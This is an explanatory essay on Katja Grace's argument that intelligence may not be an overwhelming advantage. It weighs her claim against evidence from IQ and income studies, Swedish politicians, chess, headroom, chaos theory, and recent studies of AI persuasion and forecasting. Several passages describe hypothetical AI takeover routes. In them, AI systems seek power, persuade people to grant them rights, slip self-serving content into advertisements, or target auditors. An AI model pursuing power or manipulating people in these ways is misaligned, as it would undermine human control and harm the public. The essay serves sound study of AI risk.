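# Katja Grace's argument that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage

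## What does Grace argue, and which step of the case for AI risk does it challenge?

Katja Grace argues that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage, which challenges one step in the standard case that advanced artificial intelligence threatens humanity's survival. People who make that case usually assume that a mind more intelligent than ours would end up in charge. Grace questions this because money and allies also bring power, and she knows of no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh them.

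Grace is a researcher who studies what AI will do and when. In 2014 she and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, founded AI Impacts, a project in Berkeley, California, that tries to answer questions about the future of AI that matter for present decisions. The argument comes from Grace's post *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The post is dated 31 August 2022 on the AI Impacts site and appeared on 14 October on LessWrong, a forum where people who worry about AI debate.

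AI Impacts (2022) described the post as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." Grace more modestly calls them gaps, and warns that they may be fillable, or already filled in writing she hasn't read. She wrote the list before doing a literature review, to try the arguments out on readers. So when she says a premise is missing, she means that she doesn't know what it should be.

### The case she attacks

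Grace reconstructs the case from conversations with people who work on AI risk and from her own reading. It has three steps.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably have goals. Goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals may become more consistent about it over time.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write human goals down or how to give a machine a chosen goal, and most goals give their holder a reason to want control of everything.
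3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it from humans.

She has doubts about every step, but the argument about intelligence concerns only the move from bad goals to lost human control.

Grace describes two routes to that loss of control, either of which would be enough. On the fast route, AI destroys humanity through extraordinary skill at designing technology or at scheming. It might acquire that skill in an "intelligence explosion," a cycle in which AI keeps improving AI. Destroying humanity might take enormous intelligence, or some highly destructive ideas could be within reach of minds only slightly better than ours. On the slow route, AI systems gradually gain more power and resources than humans do, on average, because they are more intelligent, and they eventually control the future.

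The objection is strongest against the slow route, which is roughly the claim that the more intelligent party eventually gets richer and stronger. It is weaker against the fast route, because an AI that could design a catastrophic weapon and get it built would not need voting rights. Money, access and helpers would still matter to some extent, though, because the AI would have to get the weapon built.

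In a footnote, Grace defines superhuman AI as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human." This low bar is easy to miss, since many people who argue about superhuman AI picture something vastly beyond us. Her own project, AI Impacts, had used the term differently three weeks earlier. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) applied it to a set of systems that together match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some.

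"Power" is also vague. Grace counts the vagueness of concepts such as "power" and "control" as one of the sixteen gaps. She also doubts that control is zero-sum, that is, that one party can gain it only if another loses it. A workable definition of power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, including against opposition.

### The argument

Set out as premises, what Grace argues is this:

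1. Intelligence helps an agent gain power and resources, all else equal.
2. So do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination.
3. AI systems may not have much of these.
4. People who expect AI to take control assume that any difference in intelligence will eventually win out over any differences in other starting resources.
5. Grace knows of no reason to think so.

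If she is right, the step from bad goals to lost control lacks support. It doesn't follow that AI would lose.

The third premise depends on what Grace calls affordances, the things a society lets someone do, such as own property, vote, sign contracts or hold office. She points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they are the president. Humans can decline to give AI any of these affordances. For example, an AI system presumably doesn't need pay to do the work its makers trained it for, so its owners keep the proceeds and the system never gets the savings it would need to start gradually gaining power. Grace does allow that a system that writes advertisements might manage to slip in material that slightly furthers its own ends.

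The word "any" makes the fourth premise stronger than it has to be. A defender of the standard case could reply that AI's actual lead in intelligence only has to outweigh its actual handicaps; the case doesn't need any lead, however small, to outweigh any handicap. I think most defenders would prefer that version, but they would then have to estimate both the lead and the handicaps, and Grace finds those estimates missing.

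Grace also separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that someone who starts with more control than a rival tends to gain a larger share of it. The second is that someone who starts out more intelligent than a rival gains a larger share, even if the rival has more of everything else. Grace finds both questionable. The first idea would favor humans over AI at the outset, because humans hold the property, the offices and the armies. A prediction of AI takeover therefore requires that the advantage from intelligence be large enough to overcome that head start.

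One could try to fill this gap by supposing that greater intelligence earns a steadily higher return on whatever one already holds, but an AI system would earn that return only if it were allowed to keep its gains, and other people have a say in that. With such a return, a party could eventually overcome any head start. If it began with 1% of all resources and its holdings grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would catch up with everyone else combined in roughly a century.

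Besides pointing out the missing theory, Grace offers evidence that cleverer people and animals don't reliably prevail. She also sketches a world in which this gap in the case for AI risk matters. Many AI systems there pursue various goals, but they own no property, can't vote, aren't paid and are treated with suspicion. They are very persuasive, however, and nobody can stop them from talking, so there is a constant risk that people will believe their claims to be an oppressed minority and hand them power. The main obstacle is that the public understands them to be "psychopaths bent on taking power for incredibly pointless ends." This picture is not very comforting, because human safety depends on the public not being talked out of this view by skilled persuaders, and persuasion is one of the things intelligence might be good for.

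### How strong is the claim?

Grace's contentious claim is that a modest lead in intelligence doesn't ensure control. She says outright that intelligence helps in gaining power. Her claim that it is one advantage among several is hard to dispute, and even someone very worried about AI could accept it.

Another passage in the post supports this last reading. Grace thinks AI systems probably can't take over the world if they are in total slightly more capable than John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on the first atomic bomb. She thinks they probably can if they are together as capable as a million present-day civilizations. So she accepts that enough cognitive ability would let AI take over, and the disagreement is about how much is enough. Someone who expects AI to far exceed human ability can agree with her that a modest lead probably isn't enough and still be just as worried.

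Whether AI can far exceed human performance depends partly on headroom, the difference between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can already play it perfectly. Grace treats headroom as a separate gap in the case for AI risk. She guesses that there is a lot of it in the domains that matter, though she doesn't find this obvious.

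Headroom is about whether much better performance is possible, whereas the argument about intelligence is about whether better performance brings power. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that a calculator beats every human at sums but dominates nobody. Conversely, a trader only slightly better than its rivals might repeatedly take their money, even in a market with very little headroom left.

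In the same part of the post, Grace also argues that humans owe their success more to shared knowledge than to individual brains, that people with AI tools may nearly keep up with AI agents, and that employers will hesitate to use systems they can't trust. She adds that few goals make taking over the universe worthwhile, that nobody has established how much AI thinking there will be or how fast AI will improve, and that the key concepts are vague.

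Despite these arguments, Grace guesses that enough of the uncertainties could turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern." But she doesn't see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Later versions

Grace later restated the case with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page last modified in September 2024. They call the case "suggestive but not watertight" and list seven counterarguments. They direct the third, about headroom, at both the fast and the slow route. The sixth is the argument about intelligence, which stays close to its original wording and ends with "We don't know why this would be the case." The people they quote as probable supporters of the case include Christiano, Grace's co-founder.

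In the new version, Grace and her co-authors leave out the list of other resources, the gap about trust, the evidence about clever people, and Grace's guess that there is plenty of headroom. The animal comparison appears on a separate page about the second species argument, which says that AI could do to humans what humans did to other species. There AI Impacts compares elephants with moths, whereas Grace had used gnats.

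The definition of superhuman AI also changes, and this matters more. In the wiki, the term means systems that match or beat every human at nearly everything and are well ahead on some tasks. This makes the argument about intelligence harder to sustain, because if those tasks include persuasion or business strategy, an AI system might use that skill to get the allies and money it lacks.

Grace and Young (2024) give the shortest version of the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*: "There are many forms of power." They find it unclear that an advantage in competence will trump all the others in time. "Competence" is a riskier word for the argument than "intelligence" because it includes being good at winning trust and making allies. The more of these skills the word covers, the fewer rival forms of power remain.

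The AI Impacts wiki also contains an argument that doesn't depend on this dispute. In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, Grace, Young and Hart describe people handing decisions to AI because AI decides better, until humans no longer steer the future. AI doesn't have to outbid or outvote anyone in this scenario, because it already runs people's affairs for them. Grace, Young and Hart counter that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people. AI Impacts' *Scenario: malign AI agents control the future*, last modified in July 2024, considers the arguments about hostile AI agents together and concludes that the risk is substantial, although no known argument for it is strongly compelling.

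In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, Grace also changed her own framing. She said she had come to think about takeover in terms of cognitive labor, the amount of useful thinking that goes toward different sets of goals. If more of it goes toward X than toward Y, she might expect X to happen, "tentatively ignoring all the other resources one might spend on things." Her 2022 argument was about those other resources, but she offered the new framing as a simplification and didn't retract the earlier point. She used it to ask how much thinking misaligned AI would have available, given that humans will have AI tools and that misaligned systems may spend most of their effort on the work people give them. She added that none of her counterarguments was decisive, and recalled a rough estimate of a 19% chance that the world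 would be destroyed, which she thought she might since have raised.

In her most recent account, the 25 April post *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace (2026) argues that AI will industrialize thinking, making it cheap, abundant and possibly very unequally distributed. Until now, each person has had one brain's worth, so the supply has been spread fairly evenly. People are also creating many new agents, the "guys" of the title, whose values nobody knows. She doubts that any one of these changes would be an extinction risk alone. The danger she sees is that most of the new thinking will end up with the new agents.

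That account doesn't depend on a single mind slightly cleverer than the cleverest human, so the 2022 objection to modest leads applies to it less. But Grace doesn't return in it to the question of why the side with most of the thinking should beat the side with the property and the law. She still thinks the danger is real. A week later, in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), she recommended a podcast by the journalist Ben Bradford as a version of "my case for AI x-risk."

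## Do more intelligent people and species end up with more power?

More intelligent people tend to earn more and hold higher office, but the differences are modest, and elephants don't control gnats despite being more intelligent. Grace uses facts like these to argue that intelligence doesn't reliably bring control. Her list is quick and partly anecdotal. Of the studies she seems to draw on, one supports her argument better than she indicates, and another supports it less well.

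### Elephants and gnats

Grace says that elephants have not "in any sense won over gnats." They don't rule gnats or obviously have more control over their surroundings than gnats do. Humans have won over elephants, but Grace attributes this mainly to the knowledge people share and accumulate, so she doesn't count it as a victory for individual intelligence.

Grace pointed out a weakness in this example years earlier, in the comments on her 2015 post *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. A reader had suggested testing whether general intelligence is useful by checking whether cleverer mammals are more successful as species. Grace doubted the test would work, because selection often operates within narrow niches. She wrote that many organisms do well while hardly moving, yet a rodent still benefits from running fast. By the same reasoning, gnats can flourish without much thought even if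 thought is very valuable to an elephant.

Elephants and gnats also hardly compete. The AI systems in the case for AI risk would want resources that humans want too, so a better comparison would be between species that fight over the same food or territory. Grace doesn't offer one. Her example does refute the idea that the more intelligent party always eventually rules the less intelligent one, but it doesn't show what happens when the more intelligent party has a reason to take over.

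### Income and wealth

Grace says that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. (Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100, and about 2% of people reach 130.) Ohio State University's press release *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that Jay Zagorsky, a research scientist there, found that each additional IQ point went with $202 to $616 more income a year. Multiplying that by 30 points gives Grace's range.

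Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans who had been interviewed repeatedly since 1979 for a nationally representative survey. He compared their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test, with their finances in 2004. A figure caption from the textbook publisher Macmillan gives the correlation between score and later income as 0.30. Squaring that correlation shows that the scores account for about 9% of the variation in income.

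Zagorsky's finding about wealth supports Grace's argument better, but she doesn't mention it. He found no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth among people in otherwise similar circumstances. According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than those with an IQ of 110. Even among people with IQs above 125, 6% had maxed out a credit card and 11% occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky thought high scorers might be saving less of their income, but his data couldn't confirm or rule this out.

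Wealth is closer to power than salary is, because a person can spend it on influence. But if the "similar circumstances" include things that intelligence helps people get, such as schooling or a good job, the comparison leaves out part of the benefit of intelligence.

The sample is also too small to study very powerful people. About 150 of the 7,403 would be in the top 2% for IQ, but a survey of that size is unlikely to include a billionaire or a head of government. Zagorsky's results describe ordinary careers, so they probably leave out the people who hold most of the world's power.

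### Who gets elected

Politicians are better evidence, since holding office is a form of power. Grace says that elected representatives are apparently smarter than average, but only slightly. This fits the findings of *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), probably the study she had in mind.

Dal Bó and colleagues studied Sweden, where the records are unusually good. Their data cover more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had results from the military's enlistment tests, which about 90% of those men took, mostly at 18. The cognitive test is scored from 1 to 9 and covers problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability. They consider it a better measure of general intelligence than the American test Zagorsky used, which depends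 more on teachable skills.

The average man scored 5.1. Losing candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.6, elected councilors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the population average and members of parliament 0.84. The figure for members of parliament is equivalent to an IQ of about 113, higher than roughly four in five men. Family background doesn't explain much of this, since the gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the public.

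Grace's "slightly shifted curve" fairly describes these averages but understates what they imply. The scores rise at every step toward higher office, and a small shift in an average can mean a large difference in odds. If members of parliament had the same spread of ability as everyone else, a man with an IQ of 130 would be about five times as likely to sit in parliament as a man with an IQ of 100, though nearly all men with an IQ of 130 would still not be members.

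Intelligence also didn't matter clearly less than character. Military psychologists interviewed the men to rate their leadership potential, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors were 0.70 standard deviations above average on that rating, almost the same as their lead on the cognitive test. The two measures aren't independent, though, because the psychologists saw the cognitive results before the interview and only interviewed men who had scored at least 5.

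The test can't distinguish the very bright from the exceptional, because everyone in the top 4% gets a 9. If extraordinary intelligence brought extraordinary political success, these scores wouldn't show it.

### Do the people in charge need less intelligence than doctors?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, compares politicians and chief executives with people in other elite jobs, using Swedish figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for 2011. The politicians' scores are a little lower here because the figures cover a single year.

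| Occupation | Average cognitive score (1–9) | Average annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 676 |

Barak and Edelman noticed that men in jobs that require planning over long periods, or for large numbers of people, have lower scores than doctors, even though these jobs pay better. They infer that extra reasoning ability has diminishing returns in long-term strategy, partly because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. If so, an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and human leaders with AI tools could compete with an AI that made its own long-term plans.

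Barak and Edelman's inference is shaky. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that a trade-off between intelligence and some other skill useful to a CEO, such as charisma, would produce the same data. They also doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. They think Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill but haven't shown that the gap is close to zero.

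Leaders can look only moderately clever even without a trade-off or diminishing returns to intelligence, because people who are outstanding at everything are so rare. Suppose that success as a leader depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that more of each always helps. People whose total is three standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, will on average be only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. Barak and Edelman put the CEOs of large Swedish companies at about 0.85.

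Among CEOs in the table, the average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest companies to 6.7 in the largest. One would not expect that if intelligence stopped mattering as decisions got bigger, so it is a reason not to read too much into the result for doctors.

The ten-trait example supports Grace's main point, since intelligence is only one of ten advantages. But it also suggests why evidence from humans might be misleading about machines. A person with an exceptional mind usually has ordinary luck, charm and connections, but an AI system's strengths might be more even. One reader, commenting on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, expected a general-purpose AI's skills to improve together, as they largely did between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas a person usually gets better at only a few things in a year. That argument applies to charm, which is a skill,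 but not to legal rights or money.

### Mensa, comedians and engineers

Grace's other evidence about humans is looser. She says that the big differences in power don't seem to be about intelligence, and that people who produce impressive intellectual work don't obviously have much more successful personal lives. She also says that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores, "isn't a major force in the world."

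Mensa shows that bringing intelligent people together doesn't necessarily create a powerful group, but it shows little else. Mensa doesn't seek power, and people who are busy running governments or companies have no particular need to join.

Grace observes that writers, actors, songwriters and comedians sometimes become very successful by displaying their intelligence to an audience. Scientists, engineers and programmers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. She reasons that if intelligence were so useful for strategic action, using it that way should bring at least as much success as showing it off. She acknowledges that the difference may just reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

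Fame and money are also poor measures of what an engineer has changed, because, as Grace stresses elsewhere in the post, most of the benefit of a new technology goes to the people who use it. In the Swedish figures, CEOs of large companies, who make decisions for a living, earned three times as much as doctors. But we can't tell from their salaries how much of their success came from good decisions and how much from being in a position to make them.

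### Are people too alike for the comparison to work?

All of this evidence compares humans with other humans. If human minds are nearly identical, these comparisons could miss a very powerful effect, just as studying people whose heights differed by a millimeter would reveal little about the value of height.

Grace anticipates this objection and answers it with chess. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 400 points higher should take about 91% of the points available in their games. A player rated 2,000 points lower can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace estimates the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 rating points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at somewhere from 400 to 2,800, based on guesses from a question-and-answer site.

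The human range is five times as large as the space below it on the low guess, and about 0.7 times as large on the high guess. The guesses differ a lot, but on either one humans take up a substantial part of the scale, at least in chess.

One reader of the post objected that Grace had moved from general intelligence, the subject of her evidence about income and politicians, to chess ratings, which measure a skill that depends heavily on practice. The reader cited research in which most measures of cognitive ability correlate with chess performance at only about 0.24, which means they account for about 6% of the variation between players. Measuring the effect of general intelligence would require comparing people who had practiced equally but differed in cognitive ability.

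This objection seems right. If Grace means general intelligence, the chess gap doesn't show that people differ much in it. If she means skill at a particular task, people do differ enormously, but then her claim that competence doesn't overwhelm other advantages looks much less plausible. Successful politicians are presumably far better at politics than the average person. Whatever its general intelligence, an AI with a similar lead in political skill would be a serious rival.

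AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects more evidence that people differ widely. It disputes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of possible minds. In one set of laboratories, the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of these gaps comes from general ability and how much from learning or non-cognitive traits, so the problem with the chess example affects most of this evidence too.

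The page also warns against drawing some conclusions from human variation. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If some of those mutations impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence regardless of how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace had illustrated the idea in 2015 with a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move. A car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken can be repaired in an afternoon, whereas building a fast car from scratch took a couple of centuries of engineering.

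Grace and AI Impacts made this point about how quickly AI would improve, but it also applies to power. If much of the variation in intelligence between people comes from damage to a shared design, then studies of intelligence, income and political office can show how much people lose by falling short of the best that design can do, but not how much a better design would gain.

### How far does the human evidence reach?

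Comparisons between people are probably the closest evidence available for an AI slightly more capable than the best human, which is what Grace means by superhuman. They become less relevant as the AI's lead grows. Zagorsky's figure of $616 per IQ point can't be extrapolated to a machine that outranks everyone, because IQ reflects a person's rank among other people.

Barak and Edelman give a reason to doubt that intelligence above the human level would make a dramatic difference. Very simple computing systems differ in what they can compute, but past a certain threshold any system can, with enough time and memory, compute whatever any other can. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans crossed a comparable threshold long ago. Since then, they argue, individual ability hasn't been the bottleneck, because many people can combine their efforts. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because one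 computer may take a second to solve a problem that takes an equivalent one a century, and speed is one of the more likely advantages of an AI.

Evidence about humans would be the best guide to AI systems while they are within the human range, so how long they spend there also matters. AI Impacts tried to measure that time by looking up when machines first matched a beginner at some task and when they matched the best people.

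*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability at the board game Go. Programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, estimated about 21 years for the computer game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020). He took the starting date of 1998 from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is the year another DeepMind system beat a strong professional, but that win doesn't establish that the system was the better player overall.

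AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from beginner to expert level at recognizing images. The test allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. The human benchmarks came from only a few people. The beginner benchmark was the median score of five people, including friends of the researchers, who got 81% right. The expert benchmark came from a single trained annotator, who made errors on 5.1% of images. Even if the estimate is off by a year or two as a result, AI crossed the human range in a small fraction of the time it took in Go.

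These dates are poor grounds for expecting AI to cross the range of human ability slowly now. They come from systems that each did one task, and AI Impacts warned that its slow examples were mostly board games. Of the three crossings, only ImageNet's began after deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had taken off. If AI systems pass through the human range in a few years, people will have little time to learn from machines of roughly human ability before they face much more capable ones.

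## How far above human performance can AI go in the tasks that bring power?

AI already argues more persuasively than elite debaters in text chats, and it roughly matches the best human forecasters. How much better it can get depends on the task. This matters for Grace's argument because an AI system with little money and few allies would need to be much more skilled than humans to compensate, which isn't possible in tasks that leave little room to improve on human performance.

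### Which tasks leave room for improvement?

Grace expects AI to have little room to outperform people at tasks they already do almost perfectly. For example, no machine will solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably than people do. She also expects little room where people already get most of the possible value. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, even a brilliant designer can't make one twice as good. Other tasks become so hard so quickly that extra ability hardly helps. For example, Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

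Grace expects AI to have a lot of room to outperform people where thinking time is the bottleneck and finishing twice as fast is twice as good, as it might be for a programmer racing to fix a security flaw. She also expects this where the best possible performance is far beyond anything people have seen. Chess may be an example, if perfect play turned out to have a very high Elo rating. People's poor methods can also leave room for AI. Before calculators, one could have guessed that machines would beat people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads. Grace suspects that her own method for thinking about macroeconomics is mostly to borrow from her intuitions about water.

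Competition leaves room for improvement too, because a lawyer who is better than the opposing lawyer wins more cases, however good both already are. But if one side can only gain what the other loses, better lawyers on both sides don't increase the total winnings. An AI could beat humans in such a contest without gaining more than a human winner would have. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally incredible virtual defense attorneys, while everything else stays the same.

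That balance holds only if both sides have the AI. A defendant with a human lawyer would lose more often to a prosecution with the AI, even if the prosecution never won a case that a human prosecutor couldn't have won. If control over the future is a contest like this, humans could lose it to an AI that never does anything spectacular.

Grace guesses that AI has a lot of room to outperform humans, but AI Impacts has most closely studied the opposite possibility, that some important tasks are too unpredictable for humans or AI to do well.

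### Why can't anyone predict a game of pinball?

In 2023 AI Impacts investigated whether chaos theory limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could do. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so detailed long-range prediction fails. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through the simple example of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the disks stand 5 cm apart. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

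Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius *R* on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at the two points they hit differ by an angle of at least *d/R*. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge at an angle of at least 2*d/R*. After they travel the distance *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld/R* apart. With *R* = 2 and *L* = 5, each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least five.

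Twelve bounces multiply the distance between the balls by 5¹², or about 240 million. If the balls started an atom's width apart, they are now 2.4 cm apart, which is more than the radius of a disk. One could hit the next disk in the center while the other missed it. Aiming more precisely than an atom's width would help little, because quantum mechanics makes a ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

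Better measurement helps surprisingly little in predicting the ball's path. Three bounces multiply any error by 125, so measuring 100 times more precisely adds fewer than three predictable bounces. A player who knows the ball's position to within a millimeter can predict its path for about two bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, which is ten million times more precise, adds only about ten more.

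AI Impacts used results like this to argue against a kind of story about AI. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because something in the chain would be chaotic, and the AI couldn't predict past it. Human brains may also be chaotic. If so, an AI probably couldn't test sentences on a simulated copy of you and pick the one that works.

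Heninger noted the obvious objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on their flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it safely. They do well by keeping the ball away from places where they can't predict its path.

Critics of the investigation thought this undermined its larger conclusion, because an agent that can act on the world only has to predict what will happen until its next chance to act. It can also react fast enough to correct errors while they are still small, or change the setup so that it has less to predict. Rapidly shaking a pendulum's pivot, for instance, can hold the pendulum upright without any forecast of where it would have swung. The critics added that the argument would prove humans powerless too, even though people who can't predict the weather a month ahead can still build roofs to protect themselves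 from it.

The critics are right that unpredictability doesn't put a general limit on power. But an AI that loses access to a chaotic system soon loses control of it. AI Impacts points out that anyone who wanted to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust their plans daily. Chaos therefore makes a single clever intervention less dangerous, and makes it matter more whether people let an AI keep intervening. That depends partly on trust and legal rights, which are among the advantages Grace thinks AI may lack.

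Another reply to Grace's post argues that the case for AI risk needs much less headroom. It only needs headroom in some valuable tasks, so that companies keep building more capable systems, and in taking over the world, meaning that AI would be better at taking over than people are at defending themselves. The lack of headroom in using a fork or playing tic-tac-toe therefore doesn't matter. However, the writers thought the claim about takeover was too clear to need an argument, and someone who shares Grace's doubts won't find it clear.

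Nobody can safely measure skill at taking over the world, but it would presumably draw on persuasion, prediction and invention, which people can test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

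### Persuasion

AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes.

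The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies themselves. They were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A conversation with a debater shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with an AI system shifted it by a further 4.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterward, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's.

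But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. It normally produced 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

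At a human pace, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion, so its advantage seems to come mostly from speed, which is one of the places where Grace expected headroom. A later model might find better arguments of the same length, but the experiment gives no evidence that today's models have.

The AI's advantage also extended to raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to one of eighteen professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, gave an average of 6.6 pence more than those who had an unrelated chat. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Giving away a few pence is against one's interests only in a narrow sense, so this counts only a little against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The experiment did not test whether the AI could persuade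 people to hand over something they would badly miss.

Most of the effect on opinions then wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

A persuader also needs an audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 Americans for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried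 to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot proposal. The open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1, which could easily be chance.

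One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did hear its arguments changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

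This evidence supports Grace's argument. The same technology was very persuasive when people had agreed to a long conversation about the topic and barely persuasive when they hadn't, and skill at arguing didn't get them to agree. But this is only partly reassuring, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. An AI seeking power also might not need to persuade the public. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems, and an auditor can't easily avoid long conversations with the system under review.

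### Forecasting

In forecasting, AI has caught up with the best humans but hasn't clearly passed them. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the most recent comparison, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

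ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

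Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see the market's price. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the best AI systems might just be copying the price. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, had made forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked the scores as of 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system both came close.

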